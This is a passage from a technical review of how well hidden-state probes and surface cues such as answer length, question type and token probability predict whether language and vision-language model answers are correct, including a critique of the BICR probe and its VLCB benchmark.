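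The brain MRI study used one neutral wording for its tumor question, so it can't show how much its result depends on that wording. The covariance formula holds for any prompt, but the 0.065 gap in confidence between Gemma-4-12B's "yes" and "no" answers might change with the wording. If another prompt made "no" the more confident answer, confidence would appear to rank right answers above wrong ones for the volunteers and below them for the patients.

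## Length, formatting and other surface cues as the baseline to beat

On the tissue patches, the tissue type MedGemma named predicted its errors much better than its stated confidence did. The answer itself is a surface cue, meaning one that can be seen without access to the model's internals. Other surface cues include the answer's length, a numbered list, a word such as "possibly" and the kind of question. Many of these cues correlate with error, and hidden states encode them too, so a probe trained to predict correctness may learn to recognise long answers or hard topics. It can then reach a high AUROC without any information about whether a particular answer is right.

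In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), a preprint on text-only models, Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 factual questions of three kinds. It got 62% right on well-known facts, 33% on obscure ones and 19% on facts from after its training data ended. A score based only on the kind of question would have an AUROC of 0.68 on these answers, even though it would give right and wrong answers about well-known facts the same score.

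Kazei's probe correctly identified whether a question was about the period after training in 98.2% of cases. Classifiers that saw only the text of the question reached 94% to 95%. They could do this without any self-knowledge because nearly every question about recent facts names a year.

### The control, step by step

Researchers can find out what hidden states add by training one classifier on the cues alone and another on the cues and hidden states.

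1. List the cues that are visible at the point where the probe takes its hidden state. At the last token of the prompt, these are the prompt's length, the question's category, the answer options and any dates or number formats. At the last token of the answer, they also include the answer's length, its lists, its hedging words and the option letter it chose. Many studies add token probability, which is cheap to record.
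2. Divide the questions into groups called folds, with all answers to one question in the same fold. Each fold serves once as test data while the classifiers learn from the others.
3. Train a classifier on the cues. It should be of the same kind as the probe, often logistic regression, and a more flexible kind is worth trying too.
4. Train another classifier on the cues and the hidden states, and test it on the same answers.
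5. Report the gain in AUROC with a 95% interval. The interval should come from resampling whole questions, since answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

The gain is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{cues and hidden states}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{cues}).$$

The gain from adding hidden states to surface cues can differ from the gap between a hidden-state probe and a cue classifier tested separately. In one test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), the cues had an AUROC of 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two together 0.734. Each probably had some information that the other lacked, although the interval for this gain just includes zero.

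Step 2 matters because a probe can otherwise score well by matching a test question to its training data, which includes other answers to the same question labelled right or wrong. Kirin reports that skipping this step inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model. The inflation isn't always large. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) deliberately split their data the wrong way as a check, so that 97.6% of the test answers shared a problem with a training answer. For the larger of their two models, the probe's AUROC rose only from 0.809 to 0.817.

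In step 4, the cues can be lost if they are compressed together with the hidden states. Hidden states are so long that researchers usually compress them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In earlier versions of the study, Kirin compressed 24,576 hidden-state values together with a handful of cues. On one set of questions, the cues kept 0.011% of the weight, so the "combined" classifier was effectively the probe alone. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the cues afterwards avoids this problem.

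Picking the best layer can also inflate the probe's score. Kazei compared the best of 29 probe layers with the best of only four baselines, which gave the probe more chances to score well by luck. A rerun with shuffled labels showed that gains of about one percentage point could arise this way.

### Taking length out of the hidden states

A researcher can subtract the effect of length from the hidden states before passing them to the probe, instead of adding length to a baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), a single-author preprint, does this for computer programs. A text-only Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote programs for 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed the task's tests. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt,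 before the model had written any code.

That hidden state has 2,560 numbers. For each one, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicts it from the length of the prompt, and kept only what the line didn't predict:

$$r_{ij} = h_{ij} - (a_j + b_j L_i).$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is number $j$ for task $i$, $L_i$ is the prompt's length in tokens, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are estimated from the training tasks only. If one of the numbers tends to rise by 0.002 per token, the formula subtracts 1.0 more from it for a prompt that is 500 tokens longer. After this subtraction, no weighted sum of the numbers correlates with length on the training tasks.

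The probe had an average AUROC of 0.881 before this step and 0.842 after it. Prompt length alone had 0.657.

A linear fit can't fully remove a nonlinear relation, so some information about length may remain. But length can't explain an AUROC of 0.842, because Di Cicco also gave the prompt length to three more flexible classifiers, and none scored above 0.657.

Task difficulty might explain the probe's performance, and the study has no baseline for it. LiveCodeBench divides its tasks into easy, medium and hard, and the model solved 40% of them on the first attempt. Suppose each tier had a third of the tasks and the model solved 85% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, which also averages 40%. A score based only on the tier would then have an AUROC of 0.87. The real pass rates may be less extreme, but adding the tier to the baseline would have been an easy check.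 The model also had to stop after 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly have learned which tasks need a long program.

Regressing out length can also remove some real information about difficulty, if long problem statements are harder for the model and its hidden state reflects that.

The published intervals of about ±0.01 come from 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks, so they are too narrow to show how much the results could vary on new tasks. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a wider interval of roughly ±0.035 around the probe's 0.881. The probe would still score far above prompt length.

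### Cues in the question and cues in the answer

Kazei used a tougher set of baselines. One classifier saw the words of the question and another saw numeric features of its text. Two more also had the subject area, and one of these had the kind of question too (well-known, obscure or recent). The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of the strongest baseline, for Qwen3-1.7B:

| What the classifiers predict | Answers | Gain from the probe |
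|---|---|---|
| Right or not, all questions | 784 | +2.4 points |
| Right or not, facts from before the end of training | 296 | +3.0 points |
| Right or not, obscure facts only | 153 | −2.5 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | +7.4 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer, recent facts only | 393 | +9.6 points |

The first three gains were no larger than the 3-to-6-point variation between folds. Under resampling, the gain on all questions remained, but the gains within the narrower groups were consistent with zero. For this model, the probe therefore added little information about correctness beyond what could be predicted from the question.

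The hidden state was much better at predicting a refusal. Kazei offers a convincing explanation, which is that the model is about to write the refusal, so the state just before the first word has to contain it. Whether an answer is right also depends on the world, and nothing forces the model to represent that.

Llama 3.2 3B is an exception. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of trivia questions, its probe beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points in samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The gain on PopQA was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference. Detecting refusals doesn't explain it either, since about 83% of Llama's gain remained when Kazei excluded them. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have made its errors easier to predict from its hidden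 states, but with three model families that is only a guess. Still, a small gain for one model doesn't show that hidden states in general add nothing.

A probe that reads the end of an answer has to compete with everything the answer's text gives away. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on a large scale in a preprint. They had two text-only Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, write 144,000 solutions each to 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The baseline used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number and length of the sentences. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the final answer is right:

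| | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Text features, gradient boosting | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Probe, after regressing out five variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |

Before evaluating the probes, the researchers decided that a lead below 0.05 would not count as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states. At 4B the lead was 0.035 (interval 0.032 to 0.039), so it is almost certainly real but below that threshold.

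Whether the probe passed depended on the baseline classifier. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, so it can use thresholds and combinations of features that logistic regression misses. Against logistic regression, the probe would have led by 0.059 at 4B and 0.071 at 8B, and passed at both sizes. A study that compares its probe only with a linear baseline may therefore overstate what the hidden states add.

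The probe missed the 0.05 margin, but it captures some information that the text features don't. Adding its score to them raised the AUROC by 0.037 at 4B (interval 0.034 to 0.040) and by 0.041 at 8B. The probe was also at a disadvantage, because an error in how the software stored positions made it take the last step's hidden state from an earlier step in about half of the solutions. However, the eleven text features describe only the solution, so a baseline that also included the problem's difficulty might have narrowed the gap.

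The last row of the table comes from regressing five variables out of the probe's score: the length of the reasoning, the length of the answer, whether the answer is a number, the problem's difficulty and its source. The result is 0.729, so these variables don't account for everything the probe detects. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.778 for the text features, because Subhnil and colleagues didn't remove the same variables from those.

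Length was even harder to beat when the task was to find the step at which a solution can no longer be rescued. A rule that always picks the point a fixed fraction of the way through the solution came within two steps of the correct one in 46.9% of 2,289 solutions by the 4B model. A probe trained for this task did no better than the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points with one way of weighting the training data, but with the other way the interval for the difference included zero.

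### Across questions and within them

A baseline can account for question difficulty only as far as someone can measure it. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question avoids this problem because the difficulty is identical. The within-question AUROC averages over only these pairs. The usual AUROC averages over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so it hardly tests whether a score can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. In one of Kirin's tests, 676 right and 59 wrong answers form 39,884 pairs, of which only 73 are from the same question.

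A probe on the last token of the prompt reads the same hidden state for every answer to a question, so it gives them all the same score and its AUROC within questions is always exactly 0.5. Di Cicco and Kazei's probes can therefore predict how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, but not which of its answers are correct. The same is true of a VLM probe that computes its score before the model has written anything.

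Kirin's preprint tests both kinds of AUROC on Ouro-RLTT, a text-only looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The model answered each logic question four times. Each question gave a few facts and rules, and the model reasoned in writing before choosing "true", "false" or "unknown". The probe used the hidden states up to the 48th token of the reasoning, and Kirin kept only answers that hadn't stated a conclusion by then.

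On a first set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability. But the number of proof steps and the prompt length together had an AUROC of 0.686 on their own. With these two cues added to the baseline, the gain from the hidden states fell from 0.243 to 0.073, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.162.

Kirin had added those two cues after seeing the result, so it ran a second test on another 1,164 questions, with the analysis fixed in advance. This time the baseline combined token probability with six facts about the question, including which option was correct. Nobody would know the correct option for a new question, but the hidden states contained it, so leaving it out of the baseline would have favoured the probe. The gain over the baseline was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval included zero depended on how the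 software happened to break ties when forming the folds. It excluded zero in 16 of the 31 ways tried.

When the probe compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of the 73 pairs (AUROC 0.740, interval 0.636 to 0.831). The baseline did so in 52%, but it is easy to beat here because the six facts are the same for both answers, which leaves only token probability to tell them apart. A simple classifier that counted the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75%. The probe's result can't be due to question difficulty, since both answers in a pair share a question, but it might be due to the visible text.

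The probe and the word counter may both be picking up on how early an answer states its conclusion. In 185 of the 237 pairs in the second set, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one did. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the remaining 52 pairs. It may mostly detect reasoning that is about to rush to a conclusion. Detecting this early would still be useful, but it doesn't establish that the conclusion is wrong.

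The result within questions hasn't carried over to other settings so far. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 57% of 102 pairs on another version of the Ouro model. Both intervals include 50%. The test also uses only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and the main result had 43 of these. A strong model produces few usable pairs on easy questions, so a researcher has to collect many more answers than for an ordinary AUROC.

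### Answer length in vision-language models

All four of these studies used text-only models. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested how well answer length can substitute for an uncertainty measure in VLMs. It uses photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. The photograph and question were clear in 150 cases, the photograph was poor in 150, the question was unclear in 150, and the two didn't fit together well in 122, mostly because the question could refer to several things. The AUROCs measure how well a score separates the problem cases from the clear ones, not whether the model's answers were right.

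One of the scores, semantic entropy, measures how widely ten generated answers spread across groups of answers that mean the same. The table compares it with the number of words in the answer, for poor photographs against clear ones. The fourth column gives the best of four scores based on repeated answers, after controlling for length.

| Model | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best score after length control | Refusals, poor and clear photographs |
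|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 71%, 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 63%, 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 51%, 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 46%, 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 24%, 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 19%, 0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 19%, 2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 8%, 1% |

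Word count beat semantic entropy on three of the eight models. Length works best on the models that often refuse to answer when the photograph is poor (last column), presumably because a refusal takes more words than the name of an object. When Wang and colleagues asked four of the models they tested for a short phrase, the refusal rate on poor photographs fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. With that prompt, length had an AUROC of 0.82 for Gemma 4 12B, below the 0.88 of the best uncertainty score.

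Wang and colleagues controlled for length in two ways and kept the lower of the two AUROCs. In one, they compared only answers with the same number of words. In the other, they subtracted the length trend they had fitted on the clear cases. For Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they also added the uncertainty score to a classifier that used only length. The AUROC changed by just 0.01, so the scores apparently added nothing to length for poor photographs on these two models. For unclear questions, the best score's AUROC stayed between 0.72 and 0.85 on every model after the control, so the scores do detect something other than length there.

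The controlled values are less precise than they look because the study scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer. At least three quarters of the answers about poor photographs reached that limit, so their scored lengths varied little. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting the whole answer changes the controlled value from 0.51 to 0.66. Changing the prompt can affect the results even more than the control does. On poor photographs, P(True) for Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 0.29, meaning it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones, and asking for a short phrase raised it to 0.79.

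The benchmark includes one VLM probe, Khanmohammadi and colleagues' BICR. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored 0.90 for poor photographs but only 0.54 when the photograph and question didn't fit together. These scores measure how well the probe separates problem cases from clear ones, so they don't show how much a VLM probe adds to surface cues in separating right answers from wrong ones.

The baseline would need cues from the image as well as from the text. Brightness, blur and image size affect the hidden states and can correlate with error. In Ferdous's food photographs, more than half of the small model's errors came from the darkest condition. A probe trained on those pictures could do well by detecting darkness, and if the baseline left out brightness, we would mistake that success for the model's self-knowledge.

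### When a cue is good enough

Someone who only wants to know which answers to check may not care where a score comes from. In the mathematics study, the text features alone gave almost nine tenths of the probe's improvement over chance for the 4B model. They don't require hidden states, so they could also work on closed models whose provider shows the full reasoning. Mason and Anand's length baseline requires only the text of the reply.

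A system can reasonably decide which questions to defer by their type alone. If it deferred all of Kazei's questions about recent facts, it would answer the remaining 38%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 30% to 47%. An operator can simply use this rule, but researchers have to beat it to show that a model has self-knowledge.

The operator needs to know which cue the score relies on, because the link between cue and error can be specific to one model or one set of questions. A length threshold based on Gemma 4 12B's answers would be useless for InternVL3.5-8B, whose answers about poor photographs are not longer than its answers about clear ones. Where length mainly detects refusals, the score may not save any work, since the user can already see from a refusal that someone else needs to answer the question.

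## Probes on the last layer: how they are trained and how well they do

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained probes for five VLMs in a preprint from May 2026. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Give the VLM an image and a question, and save the final-layer hidden state $h$ at the last token of the prompt.
2. Let the VLM answer, and mark the answer right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$).
3. After doing this for all training questions, fit a function $f$ so that $\hat{p} = \sigma(f(h))$ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.
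4. Try several settings for the classifier and keep the one that does best on validation questions, which played no part in the fitting.
5. Measure AUROC and ECE on a third set of questions.

The simplest $f$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a multi-layer perceptron, which computes many weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and feeds the results into further sums. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a typical probe computed 128 sums from the 4,096 numbers in $h$, then 64 sums from those, then one score. This probe has 532,737 parameters, compared with 8.77 billion in the VLM. Each VLM needs its own probe because models differ in their hidden states and in which questions they get wrong.

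Fitting means adjusting the parameters to lower a loss, here the weighted cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bce}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl[\,w_+\,y_i \ln \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat{p}_i)\bigr], \qquad w_+ = \frac{n_-}{n_+},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong training answers. The loss is large when the probe gives a wrong answer a score near 1 or a right answer a score near 0. Qwen3-VL-8B got 15,495 of its 20,000 training questions right, so $w_+$ is 0.29, which keeps the right answers from dominating the fit.

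The weighting hurts calibration. If the model gets 77.5% of some kind of question right, this loss is lowest when the probe gives those questions a score of 0.5. The ranking stays the same, but the scores are too low unless another part of the training corrects them.

The researchers chose settings by computing 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE) on 5,000 validation questions. They tuned only two methods, P(I Know) and their own BICR, trying 50 settings for each of five random starts. The other three trained methods kept the settings from their original papers, which puts them at a disadvantage.

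### Before the answer or after it

P(I Know), the probe described above, scores a question before the VLM has written anything. Three other trained methods in the comparison need the finished answer. SAPLMA uses the final-layer hidden state at the answer's last token. InternalInspector takes three vectors from every layer at that token, stacks them like the colour channels of an image and passes them to an image-recognition network with 11.3 million parameters. CCPS shifts the final hidden state of each answer token in five small steps and records how easily the model's most likely token changes, which should happen less easily when the answer is correct.

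Access to the answer should improve a probe's predictions, and a text-only model provides some evidence of this. Kirin found that adding hidden states from the first 48 tokens of written reasoning raised AUROC by 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089) over a baseline that already included the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

On test questions like those the probes were trained on, SAPLMA beat P(I Know) by 0.007 to 0.018 for three VLMs and nearly matched it for LLaVA-NeXT-13B. For InternVL3.5-14B, SAPLMA scored much lower, 0.674 against 0.765. That model's answers to these questions averaged 31 words, while Qwen3-VL-8B's averaged about one. The last token of a long answer is often a full stop well past the word that answers the question, which may be why its hidden state is less useful. SAPLMA also did worse for four of the five VLMs when the questions changed to medical images, but its untuned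 settings could explain part of that.

After-answer probes can also take token probabilities as extra inputs. *You Only Think Once* (2026) joins a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ from the answer to seven numbers $\mathbf{c}$, including the average and lowest log-probability of the answer's tokens, and computes

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\mathbf{w}^{\top}[\mathbf{h};\mathbf{c}] + b\bigr).$$

Its hidden state comes from a middle layer. *CLOSE* (2026) also found that hidden states about halfway through the network were best for detecting invented objects in image descriptions. However, *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) warns that choosing the best layer by comparing test results across layers is only exploratory.

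### A second copy with a black image

A model can answer correctly without using the image, for example when asked the colour of a banana. BICR (Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking) is meant to make the probe's score depend on the image. It uses the same hidden state and kind of classifier as P(I Know), but adds two losses.

For each training question, the researchers run the VLM a second time with the same text and a solid black image of the same size. This gives a second hidden state, $h^{\text{blank}}$, at the same token. The same probe scores both:

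$$\hat{p}_i = \sigma(f(h_i)), \qquad \hat{p}_i^{\,\text{blank}} = \sigma(f(h_i^{\text{blank}})).$$

The ranking loss penalizes the probe if the score for a correctly answered question isn't higher with the real image than with the black one by at least a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i \max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (\hat{p}_i - \hat{p}_i^{\,\text{blank}})\bigr)}{\sum_i y_i}.$$

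Suppose the margin $\gamma$ is 0.15 and there are three training answers, two of them right. For the first right answer, the probe gives 0.80 with the real image and 0.75 with the black one. The gap is 0.05, which is 0.10 short of the margin. For the second, it gives 0.70 and 0.40, a gap of 0.30, so there is no penalty. The wrong answer is left out of the average, so the ranking loss is 0.10 / 2 = 0.05. Training can remove this loss by lowering the first answer's black-image score to 0.65, raising its real-image score to 0.90, or doing some of both.

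The other addition is the Brier loss, the average squared gap between score and outcome:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{brier}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

It has no class weights, so it is lowest when the score equals the actual chance of being right, and it partly offsets the distortion from the weighted cross-entropy. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bce}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brier}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}.$$

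The search over settings also determined $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. The average $\lambda$ ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 across VLMs, and the average $\gamma$ ranged from 0.09 to 0.17.

The black image appears only in the ranking loss, so only training requires it. After training, a user runs the VLM once on the real image, takes $h$ and computes $\sigma(f(h))$, which requires the same compute as P(I Know).

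A probe could lower the ranking loss just by learning to recognize black images, without learning whether the model used the image. That would be useless on photographs, so only results on real images can show whether the extra training helps.

### The benchmark

Khanmohammadi and colleagues built a benchmark for this, called VLCB. All 20,000 training questions and 5,000 validation questions come from GQA, a collection of short questions about everyday photographs, such as whether a horse is to the left or right of a person. The 30,514 test questions come from seven sources:

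- GQA: 12,568 new questions
- POPE: 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph
- GMAI-MMBench: 4,549 multiple-choice questions about medical images
- MMMU-Pro: 1,720 college-level questions with four options
- MMMU-Pro again: 1,725 questions with ten options
- MME-Finance: 892 questions about financial charts
- LLaVA-in-the-Wild: 60 open-ended questions

The test therefore includes medical scans and stock charts, although the probes were trained only on everyday photographs. This is harder and more realistic than training and testing on separate parts of one collection. But GQA and POPE still make up 71% of the test questions, and nearly all the questions have short answers.

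Another model, GPT-5 mini, marked every answer by comparing it with the reference answer. One of the researchers then re-marked 350 answers without seeing the model's marks. Two answers were impossible to judge, and the two markings agreed on 342 of the other 348, or 98.3%. All six disagreements were on the ten-option, finance and open-ended questions. If one person's marks are a good standard, marking errors are too rare to change the comparison much.

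### Average results

The table gives averages over the five VLMs. The "all questions" columns are based on the pooled test questions, so sources with more questions count for more. The last column is the average of the AUROCs within each source, excluding the 60 open-ended questions.

| Score | AUROC, all questions | ECE, all questions | AUROC, average of six sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.557 | 0.380 | 0.656 |
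| Prompt Ensembles | 0.600 | 0.185 | 0.563 |
| CCPS | 0.631 | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Self-Probing (stated confidence) | 0.656 | 0.275 | 0.598 |
| SAPLMA | 0.729 | 0.122 | 0.657 |
| InternalInspector | 0.748 | 0.083 | 0.630 |
| P(I Know) | 0.766 | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| BICR | 0.786 | 0.071 | 0.681 |

Prompt Ensembles has the VLM answer the original question and ten paraphrases, then averages the token probabilities of the eleven answers. Self-Probing uses the second query described at the start, in which the model states its confidence as a percentage.

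With all questions pooled, BICR ranked answers best on each of the five VLMs, and P(I Know) was well ahead of stated confidence. When AUROC is computed within each source and then averaged, BICR's lead over P(I Know) disappears, and P(True) is level with SAPLMA. The results differ this much because pooled AUROC also rises when a score is higher on easy sources than on hard ones.

The published counts of right and wrong answers show how large that reward is. Take a score that uses only a question's source and gives every question from that source the same value, equal to the VLM's accuracy there. This is its AUROC next to those of three probes:

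| VLM | Source alone | SAPLMA | P(I Know) | BICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.701 | 0.742 | 0.772 | 0.801 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.772 | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.685 | 0.654 | 0.738 | 0.764 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.675 | 0.755 | 0.761 | 0.766 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.748 | 0.771 | 0.785 | 0.811 |

On LLaVA-NeXT-13B, a confidence score based only on which dataset a question came from does as well as P(I Know) and better than SAPLMA. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probes, which were trained only on GQA, without information about the VLM's accuracy on POPE or MMMU-Pro. They still ranked these sources sensibly, which is useful if a system receives such a mixture. For a hospital that sends only scans, the result on medical images is more relevant, and there BICR's AUROC was only between 0.597 and 0.647 across the five VLMs.

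Pooling questions across sources also makes calibration look better than it is. BICR's average ECE rises from 0.071 to 0.138 when computed within each source. Its scores are probably too low on some sources and too high on others, and these errors partly cancel when questions from different sources share bins. The ECE of P(I Know) rises more, from 0.093 to 0.213, so better calibration is the advantage BICR keeps whether the questions are pooled or separated by source.

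### What the ranking loss adds

Khanmohammadi and colleagues retrained BICR without each of its extra losses:

| Training | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 0.786 | 0.071 |
| Without the Brier loss | 0.780 | 0.085 |
| Without the ranking loss | 0.753 | 0.081 |
| Cross-entropy only | 0.753 | 0.092 |

Removing the ranking loss lowered AUROC by 3.3 points. With the loss, wrong answers scored 0.416 on average, compared with 0.492 without it, while the average for right answers hardly changed.

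The gain may be smaller than 3.3 points. The cross-entropy-only version in the last row has the same design, input and loss as P(I Know), so the two should score about the same, but P(I Know) scored higher, at 0.766. Most of the difference comes from LLaVA-NeXT-13B, where P(I Know) had an AUROC of 0.773 and the cross-entropy-only version 0.722. Results on that VLM also varied a lot between random starts. The 2.1-point gain over P(I Know) is the safer estimate, and it applies only to the pooled questions.

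The researchers also trained the probe on Qwen3-VL-8B with other images in place of the black one. AUROC fell from 0.801 to 0.678 with white images, and to between 0.70 and 0.72 with noise, blurred photographs or shuffled pixels. All are below the 0.772 that the probe reached with no second image.

The other results for these four versions suggest a mistake. Their accuracy is about 69%, but their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is only 0.33 to 0.39. If right answers are the positive class, as defined in the preprint, an accuracy of 69% on these questions means F1 must be above 0.7. The four versions therefore seem to use different labels from the black-image version, and the comparison needs to be rerun before anyone concludes that only a black image works.

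### Where the probes fail

The results by source show large differences that the averages hide. These are AUROCs for two of the VLMs:

| Source | Qwen3-VL-8B: P(True) | P(I Know) | BICR | DeepSeek-VL2: P(True) | P(I Know) | BICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 0.609 | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.588 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| POPE | 0.554 | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.535 | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Medical images | 0.606 | 0.684 | 0.647 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.597 |
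| Financial charts | 0.796 | 0.710 | 0.701 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.654 |
| MMMU-Pro, 4 options | 0.690 | 0.658 | 0.663 | 0.762 | 0.424 | 0.457 |
| MMMU-Pro, 10 options | 0.686 | 0.658 | 0.665 | 0.744 | 0.402 | 0.430 |
| All questions | 0.546 | 0.772 | 0.801 | 0.527 | 0.785 | 0.811 |

BICR gets its best pooled result, 0.811, on DeepSeek-VL2, but on that model's answers to college-level questions, both probes tend to rank wrong answers above right ones, with AUROCs of 0.430 and 0.402. These scores are unlikely to be due to chance, because the model got 185 of the ten-option questions right and 1,540 wrong, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

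The 64-token limit on answers may explain part of it. DeepSeek-VL2 got only 18.4% of the four-option questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its replies averaged about 30 words, and some were empty. Many were probably explanations that hit the limit before naming an option. A probe that scores the question beforehand would have to predict when this happens, and the short GQA answers gave it few examples to learn from.

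P(True) can use the finished reply, and it did far better on these questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues dismiss its high AUROCs on MMMU-Pro as an accident of nearly uniform scores on small datasets. I don't find that convincing, because nearly uniform scores tend to give an AUROC near 0.5, and the AUROC of 0.744 is about 11 standard errors above 0.5.

P(True) does worst on POPE. For three of the VLMs, its verdict agreed with the marking on 50.1% of the questions. One possible explanation is that the models repeated their first "yes" or "no" when asked to check their answers, which would give about 50% agreement because half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes". The preprint doesn't test this. Yes-or-no checks can work well in other settings. In *CLOSE*, asking a VLM about objects it had mentioned in a caption gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, and adding hidden states raised them only to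 0.92 to 0.96.

Two of the pooled results are also below 0.5. Prompt Ensembles had an AUROC of 0.434 on InternVL3.5-14B, although it was above 0.5 on five of the seven sources, all except the two MMMU-Pro sets. Based on the published accuracy and F1 scores, about three in ten right answers there got a score below 0.5, and almost no wrong ones did. Long explanations may be the cause again, because most words in a fluent explanation are easy to predict, while a bare option letter can have a low probability and still be right.

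The other is CCPS, which works from hidden states and had an AUROC of 0.449 on Qwen3-VL-8B. The standard deviation across random starts was 0.064 overall and 0.246 on POPE alone. This looks more like unstable training than a consistent reversal. The same method reached 0.729 on LLaVA-NeXT-13B.

A score from inside the model can also be reversed, and a small test may not reveal it. *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the spread of attention in one layer of LLaVA-1.5 to predict whether the model would change its answer when asked to verify it. The AUROC was 0.675 on 100 examples and 0.298 on 489. The study predicted answer changes rather than correctness, but a probe chosen on a small sample runs the same risk.

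### Cues available before the answer

None of the seven methods that Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared with BICR is a surface-cue baseline, so their results don't show how much the hidden states add to what is visible in the question. A probe at the last token of the prompt could use several cues:

- The kind of question. The GQA training questions fall into 104 types, and a VLM is unlikely to be equally good at all of them.
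- The length of the question and the number of options. Questions average about 7 words in POPE, 30 in the medical set and 78 in the ten-option set.
- The object the question names, since common objects may be easier to recognize.
- Properties of the image, such as darkness, blur or whether it is a scan.
- The answer the model is about to give.

The last of these matters most for short answers. The model computes the probabilities of its first answer token from the same final-layer vector. Qwen3-VL-8B's GQA answers average 1.1 words, so a pre-answer probe has access to nearly the whole answer and to its token probability. The baselines also leave out plain token probability, which did well on Ferdous's food photographs. Prompt Ensembles is the closest baseline, but it also uses ten paraphrases.

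BICR's ranking loss gives little reward for using cues in the question, because the text is the same with the real image and the black one. But the cross-entropy loss still rewards using them, and neither loss discourages using cues in the image.

*Pinocchio* (2026) trains a separate model to judge whether an answer is right, using the question, any images and the answer, but no hidden states from the model that wrote it. Adding the names of the benchmark and the answering model raised its AUROC from 0.813 to 0.863. That increase is larger than BICR's whole gain over P(I Know), but the two gains were measured on different questions and models, so they don't show that Pinocchio's predictor would beat BICR.

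Scoring within groups removes some of these cues. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* reports how well its VLM probes predict correctness, both overall and among questions with the same number of candidates. An equivalent test for VLCB would compute AUROC within each GQA question type and train a classifier on question type, length and first-token probability, using the same 20,000 questions. If BICR still performed better, those cues could not explain its advantage.

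## Interventions on the model: why the stated number and the internal signal differ

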